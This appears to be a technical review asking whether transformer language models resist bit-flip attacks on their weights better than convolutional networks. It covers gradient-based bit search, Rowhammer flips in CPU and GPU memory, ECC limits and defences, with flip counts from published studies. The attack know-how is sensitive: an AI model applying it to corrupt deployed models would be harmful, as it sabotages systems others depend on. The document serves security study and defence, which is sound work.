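# Are transformer language models more robust to bit-flip attacks than convolutional networks?

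## What a bit-flip attack is, and how the two kinds of network store their weights

A bit-flip attack disables a neural network by changing a few of the bits that store its weights. The attacker does not touch the inputs or the training data. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) named the attack in *Bit-Flip Attack*. They flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in an image classifier, and its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes. The classifier, ResNet-18, was a convolutional network, the type that then dominated image recognition. Most large AI systems today are transformers, including the language models behind chatbots. Researchers commonly think that transformers withstand bit flips better because they are large and have more weights than they need. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as withstanding an attack.

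### From a weight to its bits

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic steps. In each step, it multiplies a list of numbers by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. ResNet-50, a convolutional network often used in these experiments, has about 25.6 million weights, while large language models have billions.

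Memory holds each weight as a short string of bits. The usual format is floating point, which is scientific notation in binary. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, or 1.25 × 2⁻³. The 32-bit version of the format (FP32) uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (here −3) and 23 for the fraction (here 1.25). Flipping the sixteenth bit of the fraction changes the number in its sixth decimal place, while flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, about 5 × 10³⁷. The 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 have the same three fields.

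The alternative is quantised storage, which saves space by keeping each weight as a small integer and letting a whole group of weights share one scale factor. In the 8-bit scheme that Rakin and colleagues attacked, the scale factor is the largest weight in the layer divided by 127, and the integer *q* comes from its eight bits by the rule

$$q = -128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + 16\,b_4 + 8\,b_3 + 4\,b_2 + 2\,b_1 + b_0$$

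Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, so the scale factor is 0.005. The weight 0.15625 then rounds to the integer 31, stored as 00011111, and the network uses 31 × 0.005 = 0.155. Flipping the last bit gives 30, or a weight of 0.150. Flipping the first bit gives 31 − 128 = −97, or a weight of −0.485. This error is large, but the weight is still about the same size as others in its layer.

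A convolutional filter and a transformer's attention matrix are both stored as long arrays of numbers, in the same formats and on the same memory chips, so a given flip changes a given stored number by the same amount in either. If transformers are more robust, the reason must be how many weights they have, the values of those weights, or how a wrong weight affects the rest of the network.

### What each network does with a wrong weight

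A convolutional layer takes a grid of numbers (at the first layer, the pixels of an image) and slides a small filter across it, typically three cells by three. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and writes the sum into a new grid. A layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each producing its own grid, and the next layer takes the whole stack as input. Since a filter uses the same weights at every position, one wrong weight can corrupt an entire grid. In a ResNet, a residual connection adds each block's input to its output. This lets the input bypass a damaged layer, but it also carries forward any error already in the sum.

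Many convolutional networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each grid. In ordinary use this does not suppress an outsized value, because it rescales by averages recorded during training, which do not change when a weight does. Hong and colleagues checked this on a small digit-recognition network by counting the weights in which flipping a single bit could remove more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. The share was 47% in the plain network and 49% in a version with batch normalisation. The function applied after the sum mattered much more. In another small network, where the usual function set negative sums to zero, half of the weights were vulnerable. A replacement that let negative values through raised the share to 99%, presumably because large negative errors were no longer set to zero.

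A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and a small patch of the image in a vision transformer. Each block has two parts. The attention part multiplies every vector by weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then scores each token's query against the keys of other tokens and uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, with one matrix that expands the vector and another that shrinks it. Each part adds its result to its input through a residual connection, and in most language models this running sum extends from the first block to the last. An error that enters the sum early therefore stays in the input to every later block, and attention can copy it from one token to others.

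Transformers normalise too, by a rule that does react to a spike. Layer normalisation takes the mean and the spread afresh from each vector. Say a flip has made one coordinate of a 4,096-coordinate vector enormous while the rest remain ordinary. However enormous it was, the spike comes out of layer normalisation at about √4095, or 64. The other 4,095 coordinates all come out very close to −1/64, and the differences among them, which carried the information, nearly vanish. So normalisation keeps the numbers finite, and for a modest error that is real protection. For a large one, it leaves the next layer with hardly anything to work on except the error. (Many recent models skip the step of subtracting the mean. The other coordinates then shrink towards zero, with much the same result.)

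### Random flips and chosen flips

Ordinary memory faults hit bits at random, and neural networks tolerate many of them. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in the 8-bit ResNet-18, its accuracy fell by 0.6%, but flipping 13 bits chosen by a search was enough to destroy the same network's accuracy.

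Progressive bit search, which Rakin and colleagues introduced, ranks bits by gradient, meaning how steeply the network's error rises as each bit changes. Computing a gradient requires the weights, so this literature usually assumes that the attacker has a full copy of the model, which security researchers call a "white-box" assumption. The attacker needs little else. For the ResNet-18 attack, Rakin and colleagues used a sample of 256 images without the correct labels. The white-box assumption plainly holds for openly published models. It can hold in part for private ones, since many companies build on a public model and leave some of its layers unchanged. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker can target these shared layers.

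An attacker who knows which bit to flip may not be able to flip it. Hong and colleagues call an attacker who can place a flip "surgical" and one who cannot "blind", and they note that a blind attacker gains little from knowing the weights. Even a surgical attacker cannot flip every bit, so the search in *DeepHammer* (2020) uses a map of the victim's memory to skip any bit that the hardware cannot flip in the required direction. Most published flip counts come from simulations in which any bit can be flipped, so an attacker on a real machine may well need more flips than the published count.

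### How flips happen in hardware

The standard physical way to flip bits is Rowhammer. Computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it many times a second. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that repeatedly opening and closing one row makes cells in nearby rows leak faster, and some lose their bit before the next refresh. A program can therefore corrupt data it has no permission to write. The effect appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every module made in 2012 or 2013.

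Those were the main memories of ordinary computers, but neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer flips in GPU memory. They found eight on one NVIDIA A6000 workstation card with error correction switched off, and none on the two other cards they tried. Their attack was partly targeted, since they knew which bit within a number would flip but left to chance which weight the number was. For each of five convolutional networks stored in FP16, they tried 50 placements of the weights in memory and kept the worst result. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and these cut every network's accuracy from between 57% and 80% to 0.12% or less. With one of these flips, the average loss passed 99% of the original accuracy after only eight placements. Two other flips hit the fraction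 and had almost no effect. They did not test transformers.

The number of flips then rose quickly. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 cards and found nearly all the A6000s vulnerable, with an average of 129 flips per bank (a section of a memory chip), compared with two in the earlier work. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reached between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation card, again with error correction off. That is close to the worst figures for ordinary computer memory.

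A different kind of attack makes the choice of network almost irrelevant. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the page tables, the GPU's record of which program may use which part of memory, and gained the ability to read and write all of that memory. They copied out a language model's weights, which would give an attacker the knowledge that the white-box assumption requires. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication code, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without altering a weight. An attacker with that much control can overwrite any weight, so it no longer matters which memory cells can be flipped or how well the weights tolerate flips.

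Until GPUThor, the standard defence against these bit flips was error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores check bits alongside the data. On these cards, it appears to use one extra byte to protect each group of 16 bytes. The code repairs any single flip in a group and detects two flips but can't repair them. Three or more can go undetected, and the code may then corrupt the data further while trying to repair it, without reporting an error. In *RowHammer*, a summary of their original paper, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) had warned that simple codes of this kind could not stop every such error, because they had seen up to four flips close together.

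The GPUThor experiments largely support them. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues' per-bank figures for the four cards add up to almost 190,000 flips. Among these they found 387 groups with two flips and only two groups with three. ECC would have repaired nearly all of the flips, but at such volumes the exceptions are frequent enough to exploit. With ECC on, which they could test only on the A6000, an uncorrectable error occurred about once an hour and disabled the GPU until it was reset. They also used multi-bit errors to take full control of the host computer. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer considers it sufficient by itself, according to its August 2026 guidance as relayed by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research.

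ECC remains a serious obstacle to corrupting weights. Silent damage by hammering requires three flips within the same eight FP16 weights, and an attacker who needs to flip one particular bit in one particular weight will rarely find three flips there. Lin and colleagues got no flips from the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, nor from cards with HBM, the stacked memory of the data-centre GPUs on which the largest language models mostly run. Such models may therefore be safer from Rowhammer at present for reasons unrelated to their being transformers. Sims notes in a TechSpot article, *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, that nobody has reported Rowhammer in the wild.

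### Two meanings of "robust"

In the first sense, robustness is the smallest number of flips that an attacker who chooses the bits needs to make the network fail, for example by reducing its accuracy to that of guessing. A larger number means a more robust network. In practice nobody can compute this minimum, because there are too many combinations of bits to try. A search that succeeds with 13 flips shows that 13 are enough, but three might have been enough too. Rakin and colleagues ran their search five times on one small 8-bit network, ResNet-44, with different sample images, and needed between 6 and 22 flips. When a paper reports that a transformer took more flips than a convolutional network, the transformer may be more robust, or the search may work less well on it.

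The second meaning is the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit does noticeable harm. Sampling gives a decent estimate here. In five large convolutional networks in FP32, Hong and colleagues found that between 42% and 49% of the sampled weights contained a bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. Since at least one of the 32 bits in each of those weights is that harmful, a random flip does this much harm at least 1.3% to 1.5% of the time, depending on the network.

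A network can be robust to random bit flips but still vulnerable to a targeted attack. Suppose a single flip can destroy a network, and we add a billion weights that have no effect on its output. A random flip will now almost certainly land on a useless weight, but an attacker can still destroy the network by flipping the same bit as before. Even the protection against random faults is smaller than it looks, because memory faults occur at some rate per bit. The larger network therefore suffers more faults, and the expected number that hit a harmful bit stays the same. The argument that transformers are safer because they have weights to spare is strongest when a fixed number of flips falls at random, whereas in a white-box attack the attacker chooses which bits to flip.

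## Where the belief that transformers are more robust came from

Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues stated the belief most clearly in *GenBFA* (2024; the 2025 journal version is titled *AttentionBreaker*), which set out to refute it. They wrote that earlier research suggested transformers were inherently more robust to bit-flip attacks than traditional deep networks, then disabled an eight-billion-weight language model with three flips. They cited two papers for the earlier research, but neither supports the claim. One proposes a defence for transformers, and the other compares how transformers and convolutional networks cope with altered images.

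Some later papers repeat the belief without citing a source. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) attribute it to "earlier assumptions" about the scale, modularity and redundancy of language models, and they make the same point in *TFL* (2026). They had a natural reason to mention the belief, since both papers describe attacks on language models with results that contradict it. People who argued for the belief seem harder to find.

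### What *Forget and Rewire* reports

The cited defence comes from *Forget and Rewire*, in which Nazari, Makrani and colleagues (2024) throughout the paper treat transformers as vulnerable. Their slides for the USENIX Security conference list "Vulnerable to Bit Flip Attack" among the properties of transformers, just after efficiency and scalability. The paper describes certain weights as Achilles' heels, where flipping one bit can ruin the model. Nazari and colleagues studied transformers because other researchers had examined bit flips in other networks at length but had largely neglected transformers. They tested no convolutional networks and leave these to future work.

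The misreading may have come from the subtitle, which refers to enhancing "the resilience of transformer-based models". In the abstract, Nazari and colleagues attribute the potential for this to the transformer's architecture, particularly its linear layers (the plain weight matrices). They mean that the defence suits a transformer, but a hurried reader could think they mean that a transformer is resilient without it.

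Without the defence, their models were not especially robust. They built three small vision transformers, with 3.2, 9.6 and 19.1 million weights, and trained each on a different set of images. The models lost 10% of their accuracy after an average of 13, 15 and 19 flips. In longer attacks, between 38 and 112 flips lowered accuracy by 27 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model and on how much the attacker knew. They also applied the defence to two larger models, the vision transformer ViT-B and a version of the language model BERT, but give no flip counts for either.

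It would be unfair to compare these figures with the 13 flips that reduced ResNet-18 to guessing, though doing so could suggest that transformers are more robust. Nazari and colleagues don't make that comparison. The images, the failure thresholds and the attacker's aim all differ. Nazari and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, and they consider single flips that wreck a model unattractive because the output often turns into invalid numbers. They also report that one flip is enough for some transformers if the attacker only wants the model to fail.

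The defence works by splitting the job of an important weight between two weights. Take a neuron with three inputs:

$$Y = X_1W_1 + X_2W_2 + X_3W_3$$

Suppose the inputs are 4, 0 and 3, with $W_1 = 0.5$ and $W_3 = 0.2$, so that $Y = 2.6$. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, so a gradient search picks $W_1$. $W_2$ has no effect, because its input comes from a "dead" neuron, one whose output stays near zero. The defence disconnects the dead neuron, overwrites $W_2$ with a copy of $W_1$, and sends half of $X_1$ through each copy:

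$$Y = 2 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.2 = 2.6$$

The output is the same, but the search now picks $W_3$. An attacker who flips the sign of $W_1$ anyway moves the output by 2 instead of 4.

When Nazari and colleagues treated a tenth of the weights in each layer this way, the three small models withstood 46, 51 and 58 flips before losing 10% of their accuracy. The protection is weaker against an attacker who knows exactly which weights they rewired. In one such test, the attacker needed 1.68 times as many flips as on the undefended model. Nazari and colleagues report that the defense lowers accuracy by less than 2%.

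### Altered images and altered weights

The other citation, *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), studies changes to the input and leaves the weights intact. It finds that transformers are not more robust than CNNs to deliberate attacks on the input.

Earlier papers had concluded that transformers were more robust, but Bai and colleagues objected that these papers had compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, to a vision transformer with 86 million, and had trained them differently. They instead paired ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about 22 million weights, and trained the two to similar accuracy on ordinary images (76.9% and 76.8%). They then tested both on adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to cause mistakes. At the standard strength of attack, both networks failed completely unless their training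 had included such images. With that training, DeiT-S got 40.3% right and ResNet-50 got 32.3%. When they replaced ResNet-50's activation function, which sets negative sums to zero, with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use, ResNet-50 also got 40.3% right.

An attack that pastes textured patches onto the image gave a similar result. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%, but ResNet-50 reached 52.4% after training on some of the same varied images as DeiT-S. Transformers kept an advantage on unusual images that nobody had designed to fool a network. On one set of difficult real photographs, DeiT-S scored 12.2%, against 6.3% for ResNet-50 with the best training recipe Bai and colleagues found. They credit self-attention for the advantage.

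Even that advantage is weak evidence of robustness to bit flips. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, changing the input by $\delta$ changes the output by $W\delta$, while changing the weights by $\Delta W$ changes it by $\Delta W x$. In an adversarial image, $\delta$ is small and spread over thousands of pixels. A bit flip gives $\Delta W$ a single non-zero entry, which may be very large, and the error affects every image the network processes from then on. Training on varied images exposes a network to many values of $\delta$, but ordinary training never exposes it to such a $\Delta W$.

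Making a model more robust to bit flips can make it less robust to adversarial images. Nazari and colleagues found this when they tested their defended models on such images. Rewiring a few weights made the models slightly harder to fool, but rewiring more made them easier to fool, even though it continued to raise the number of bit flips an attacker needed.

Bai and colleagues' complaint about unfair comparisons does apply to bit-flip attacks. An eight-billion-weight language model differs from ResNet-50 in architecture, size, task, training data and often number format. Any of these could explain a difference in their flip counts.

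### Random errors in the arithmetic

Better support for the belief comes from work on ordinary hardware faults. *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared four vision transformers with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, all in INT8. The researchers flipped random bits in the results of multiplications and additions while the networks classified 10,000 images. Accuracy began to fall at about three errors per ten billion bits of computation for ResNet-18, and at about nine for two of the vision transformers, Swin-T and CaiT. As the error rate rose further, the transformers' accuracy also declined more gradually, while the ResNets' accuracy dropped quickly to zero.

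Xue and colleagues attribute part of this robustness to softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions. Its outputs lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an error in the scores can spread. But they also found that transformers do more of their computation in non-linear functions such as softmax and GELU, and that errors inside those functions hurt transformers more than the corresponding errors hurt a ResNet.

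This is a real difference between the two kinds of network, and measuring it as a rate is fair to both, since a network that does more arithmetic also suffers more errors. But an error in one multiplication affects only the current image, while a flipped weight stays wrong until someone reloads the model. The errors were also random, not chosen by an attacker. The experiment therefore supports robustness to random faults but has little bearing on how few flips an attacker would need.

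### Weights to spare

There are sensible reasons to believe that transformers are more robust, even though the belief is badly sourced. The most common reason is redundancy. Nazari and colleagues found many neurons in transformers that hardly affected the output, and note that engineers can typically remove 10 to 15% of the neurons in a linear layer without losing accuracy. Redundancy should make most random bit flips harmless, and the harmless share should rise with the share of redundant weights.

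Spare weights would help against chosen flips only if they duplicated the important ones, and many of them are idle. In the example above, $W_2$ could not replace $W_1$ until the defence had copied $W_1$ into it. Another experiment by Nazari and colleagues suggests the same. They pruned the least significant 20% of their undefended vision transformers, and the number of flips needed fell from 13, 16 and 20 to 11, 14 and 17, a smaller change than the ordinary variation in their results. The pruned parts had apparently given little protection.

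The prediction about random flips largely holds, with exceptions. *Rotated Robustness*, a 2026 paper on defending language models, reports a test that randomly flipped three of every 10,000 weight bits in OPT-125M, a small language model. In the worst trial, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) reached 6,442. The researchers traced failures of this kind to single bits, each of which could cause such a failure on its own.

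In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) studied six quantised convolutional networks and found that a flip at a random position almost always did little damage, as in transformers. Anyone arguing that redundancy makes transformers more robust therefore has to show that they have more of it than convolutional networks of similar size, not just that they have idle weights.

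### Modules that cover for one another

Another argument is that when one part of a transformer fails, other parts make up for it. There is good evidence that something like this happens. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a language model with output recorded on other prompts, and found that another attention layer compensated. It also found that disabling one layer affected only a few later layers.

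If this applied to bit flips, damaging one module would reduce performance by less than the module normally contributes, and an attacker would have to damage several at once. That would raise the minimum number of flips needed, so the argument is directly relevant to attacks that choose which bits to flip.

The Hydra experiments disturbed a layer differently from a bit-flip attack. The replacement output was wrong for the prompt, but it came from the same layer in normal use, so it was presumably of ordinary size. A bad flip can make the output so large that layer normalisation nearly erases everything else, including the information a later layer would need to compensate. A model that can compensate for missing information may therefore not be able to compensate for a bad flip.

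*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that the network responds to damage at all. It argues that compensation is a "standing coefficient", meaning that the later component's capacity to offset the earlier one exists all along and disabling the earlier one only reveals it. On that account, no repair mechanism would switch on after a flip. A fixed offset might still reduce a modest error, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to cope with one far outside the normal range.

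It is also unclear why convolutional networks should lack this protection, since ResNets have residual connections too.

### One weight among billions

The language model Llama 3.1 8B has about 320 times as many weights as ResNet-50, according to Guo and colleagues' figures. One might therefore expect each weight to matter about 320 times less, and attacks on larger models to need more flips. If every weight had roughly equal influence, this would be true for chosen flips as well as random ones.

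But a weight first acts within a single sum, and the sums in the two networks are of similar length. In a transformer whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, a typical sum has 4,096 terms, while a three-by-three filter that reads 512 grids in the last stage of ResNet-50 has 4,608. A typical weight therefore has about the same share of its sum in either network. The language model has far more sums, and later layers may dilute an error in any one of them, but the ratio of 320 greatly overstates the difference where the error begins.

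A small average share also leaves room for a few very influential weights. For a small change $\Delta w$ in a weight, the model's loss $L$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta w$$

An attacker looks for the weight and bit that make this product largest. A bigger model may have a lower average gradient, but it also offers more candidates for the maximum. *SilentStriker* (2025) calls it a paradox that scale suggests redundancy but the model depends on a sparse set of critical weights. In floating point, flipping one exponent bit can also make $\Delta w$ so large that the starting share hardly matters. *What Makes Vision Transformers Robust Towards Bit-Flip Attack?* (Zhou, Kundu and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger vision transformers are less robust, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

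### The size of the search

Perhaps critical bits exist but nobody can find them. An eight-billion-weight model in INT8 has 64 billion weight bits. Testing each of them for one second would take about 2,000 years, and that covers only single flips. If so, attacks on large models will either be slow or target less damaging bits and so use more flips than necessary.

This protection is practical and could be valuable, but it doesn't change the minimum number of flips an attack needs, and a poor search can make a fragile model look robust. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Almalky and colleagues (2025) in which language models seemed fairly tolerant of a gradient-based attack, but the attack could flip only sign bits. Guo and colleagues' own search found single flips that pushed language models' performance below chance.

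Searching for weights to attack also takes much less computation than it used to. In a model with 14.8 billion weights, Guo and colleagues had to score only 15,569 candidates instead of 14.8 billion, and their searches took tens of minutes. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) presents a method that chooses weights by their size and needs neither data nor optimisation.

Abumandour and colleagues went further and chose targets from a network's general design, without reading its weights. In simulations where they could flip any bit they chose, they reduced six convolutional networks and four language models to chance accuracy. The attack worked in at least 81.5% of runs on every model, and the median successful run used no more than 24 flips. Against this kind of attack, having more weights to search gives a language model no advantage over a convolutional network.

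## How a few chosen flips break a convolutional network

People once believed that convolutional networks were robust too. Hong (2020), in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, traces this belief to "Optimal Brain Damage", a 1990 paper by Yann LeCun, which showed that one could remove 60% of a network's weights without hurting its performance. Later researchers removed up to 90%, and in one set of tests thousands of random bit flips lowered accuracy by only 7% on average. Rakin and colleagues list this reputation as a reason few had worried about attacks on weights. Hong objects that these experiments measured either the best case, where weights are removed because they don't matter, or the average case, while an attacker looks for the worst case.

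In 2019, two groups searched for the most damaging bit flips. Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in networks stored in FP32. Rakin and colleagues attacked 8-bit networks, where a single flip rarely does much damage, so they needed a way to find flips that do damage together.

### Progressive bit search

Progressive bit search adds one flip at a time because there are too many combinations to try them all. The 8-bit ResNet-18 has 93 million weight bits, so even the possible pairs of flips number about 4 × 10¹⁵.

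To rank the bits, it needs an estimate of how much the loss would change if each one flipped. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives ∂L/∂w for every weight in one pass. The chain rule, which Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *ZeBRA*, write out for this purpose, converts that into a gradient for each bit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\cdot\frac{\partial w}{\partial b_i}$$

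In the 8-bit format with scale factor $s$, the last term is $2^i s$ for the seven lower bits and $-128s$ for the top bit. The first-order estimate given earlier for a weight then becomes, for a bit that changes from $b_i$ to $\hat{b}_i$,

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}\,(\hat{b}_i - b_i)$$

If the weight 0.155 from earlier (bits 00011111, scale factor 0.005) has a gradient of −2, flipping its top bit lowers the weight by 0.64 and raises the loss by an estimated 1.28. Flipping the last bit lowers the weight by 0.005, for an estimated rise of 0.01. Flipping the second bit would raise the weight by 0.32 and reduce the loss, so the search does not flip it.

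Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Run a sample of images through the network and compute the gradient of every bit. The undamaged network's own answers serve as the correct ones, which is why the attacker needs no labels.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the steepest gradient, flip it, measure the loss on the sample, and flip it back.
3. Compare the layers and permanently flip the bit that produced the highest loss.
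4. Start again on the damaged network, which now has different gradients, until accuracy falls to the target.

For ResNet-18, a round costs one gradient computation and about twenty trial runs, one for each layer.

The search uses trial runs because the gradient estimate assumes a small change, and flipping a top bit makes a large one. The trial runs correct the estimate when the search compares layers. Within a layer, the search still relies on the gradient, and by default it never tests the second-ranked bit. It also chooses each flip without accounting for later ones. In one attack on a 4-bit ResNet-56, it made 23 flips but left only 21 bits changed, evidently because it flipped one bit and later flipped it back, so 21 flips would have done the same damage.

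On ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, Rakin and colleagues report the median number of flips over five trials for each network. The median was 13 for ResNet-18 and 17 for AlexNet, an older network with 61 million weights. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 took 11 each, although ResNet-50 has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the medians for ResNet-20, -32, -44 and -56 were 10, 12, 11 and 18. Storing the weights in six or four bits instead of eight made no consistent difference.

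Nearly all the damage depends on the search that chooses which bits to flip. In the control test mentioned earlier, 100 random flips barely affected ResNet-18. *DeepHammer* reports a similar result for ResNet-20, and that a single random flip in an 8-bit network caused no observable loss 99% of the time.

### One flip in floating point

Breaking an FP32 network requires no such search. Rakin and colleagues made a floating-point ResNet-18 useless by flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight.

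Hong and colleagues measured how common such weights are in 19 convolutional networks. In eight small networks that read handwritten digits, they tested the effect of flipping every bit of every weight, one at a time. Doing the same for VGG16, which has 138 million weights, would have taken 942 days, so they took shortcuts with the larger networks. For the five ImageNet networks, they flipped only the top exponent bit, in samples of 20,000 weights. This misses any harm from flipping other bits, so the figures for those networks are probably a little low.

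In 18 of the 19 networks, between 41% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable, again meaning that one flip could remove more than a tenth of the accuracy. One would expect about half if most positive weights are vulnerable and most negative ones aren't. Flipped negative weights produce large negative sums, which the network usually sets to zero. The exception was the network described earlier that lets negative values through.

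When Hong and colleagues raised the threshold from a loss of a tenth of the network's accuracy to a loss of 80%, the share of weights that could cause such a loss barely changed in ResNet-50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. Nearly every weight in those networks that could do noticeable damage could therefore also cause a catastrophic loss of accuracy.

According to the abstract, most of the 19 networks had a bit that could remove over 90% of the accuracy by itself, but according to the introduction, all of them did. The discrepancy may come from measuring the loss relative to the starting accuracy. A ten-class network that gives the same answer to every picture still gets about 10% right, so if it started at 84%, it has lost only 88% of its accuracy. Either way, a convolutional network in FP32 typically had at least one bit that could ruin it.

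Two of Hong and colleagues' comparisons bear on the argument from spare weights. Doubling the width of every layer in the basic digit network left the vulnerable share at 50%, so the wider network had about four times as many vulnerable weights. InceptionV3 had one of the lowest shares, 40.8%, and they suspected that its auxiliary classifiers, which are used only in training, were the reason. When they left these out of the count, the share rose to 46.5%, so the idle weights had lowered only the chance that a random flip would do harm.

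### Why the 8-bit network needs about a dozen

A bit flip can't make an 8-bit weight as enormous as it can make an FP32 weight. Flipping the top bit changes the weight by 128 steps, and the largest weight in the layer is 127 steps, so a single flip changes a weight by at most about the size of the layer's largest weight.

Hong and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network. In FP32, 49% of its weights were vulnerable to a single bit flip, and in an 8-bit version none were. They did not test combinations of flips, which might still damage the 8-bit version.

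They also showed that the damage comes from the oversized outputs that a corrupted weight produces. When they capped each neuron's output at 6 in AlexNet, leaving the weights in FP32, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 2.8%. This cap also cut accuracy without bit flips from 57% to 40%. Capping each layer at the largest output seen in normal use avoided that loss and still reduced the share to 5.3%. VGG16 benefited less, and 12% of its weights remained vulnerable under either cap.

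A dozen bounded errors are enough partly because some sums are short. A filter in the first layer of ResNet-20 covers three by three pixels in three colours, so it adds only 27 products. If the products vary independently around zero, their sum is typically about √27, or 5.2, times the size of one product. If the largest weight in the layer is four times a typical one, a top-bit flip adds an error of about four typical products, which is most of the normal size of the sum. In a filter that adds 4,608 products, the normal sum is about 68 times a typical product, so the same flip shifts it by only 6%. This calculation is rough, since neighbouring pixels are far from independent, but it illustrates why a flip matters more in a short sum.

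An error in the first layer also passes through every later layer, and further flips add to the disturbance. *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) recorded where the search made its flips. In ResNet-20, the first layer has less than 0.2% of the weights, but it received 21% of the flips and accounted for 24% of the damage. In VGG-11, the first layer received 22% of the flips and accounted for 51% of the damage.

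Flips in the last layers can also break a network, because an error there directly changes the class scores. *DeepHammer* describes a VGG-11 that failed after three flips, all in its last three layers.

### The test on real memory

Rakin and colleagues simulated their flips, but in *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan carried out the attack on an ordinary desktop computer with DDR3 memory. They attacked 12 combinations of network and task, all quantized to 8 bits, and reduced the accuracy of each to roughly chance or below. The minimum number of flips needed ranged from 2 to 24, and inducing them took less than ten minutes in each case.

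The damaged networks gave nearly every image the same answer rather than guessing at random. In a ten-class test, that answer is right about a tenth of the time. With 18 flips, Yao and colleagues made a ResNet-20 put 99.6% of all test images in a class they had chosen.

Yao and colleagues thought that larger networks might be more robust, and some of their results support this. Breaking VGG-16 took 13 flips, while breaking VGG-11 took three. When they doubled the width of ResNet-20, it still had 14% accuracy after 30 flips, while the ordinary version had dropped to 11% after 21. These results are evidence that extra weights can help against chosen flips, at least within one design, but the pattern doesn't hold across designs. ResNet-20, the smallest network they tested, has 270,000 weights and took seven times as many flips to break as VGG-11, which has 132 million.

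They also suggested that residual connections protect a network, since all of their ResNets needed more than 20 flips to break. If so, transformers should benefit too, because they also have residual connections. But so does MobileNet-V2, and two flips cut its accuracy from 72% to 0.19%.

On real memory, a larger network can be easier to attack. When Yao and colleagues assumed that only one in a thousand of the memory cells they knew to be flippable would flip, the attack still succeeded on AlexNet and VGG-11 but failed on ResNet-20, whose weights occupy so little memory that few usable cells were left. A language model occupies far more memory than any of these networks, so an attacker has more places to look for a usable cell.

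A network has more than one set of weak bits, so a defender can't stop the attack by protecting a single set. The search found three separate sets, of 13, 18 and 20 bits, in the same VGG-16, and flipping any one of them disabled the network. Yao and colleagues then protected the bits that each search found and ran the search again. After ten rounds, the attack was about as effective as before.

### How far the count varies

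Rakin and colleagues had needed a median of 10 flips to break ResNet-20. The attack in *DeepHammer*, a paper by some of the same researchers, needed 21. The restrictions of real memory explain little of the difference, because a simulated attack without them still needed 20. The counts from other attempts differ by more. All the counts below are for 8-bit networks that the attacker reduced to about the level of guessing.

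| Network and images | Rakin and colleagues, median of 5 runs | *DeepHammer*, fewest flips | Park and colleagues, mean of 50 runs | Hector and colleagues, range of means over 5 trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21 | 30.3 | 7.0–27.4 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 12 | – | 23.5 | – |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 11 | – | 30.8 | – |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 18 | – | 22.4 | – |
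| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | – | 3 | – | 42.6–113.2 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 13 | 24 | – | – |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 11 | 23 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 11 | 23 | – | – |

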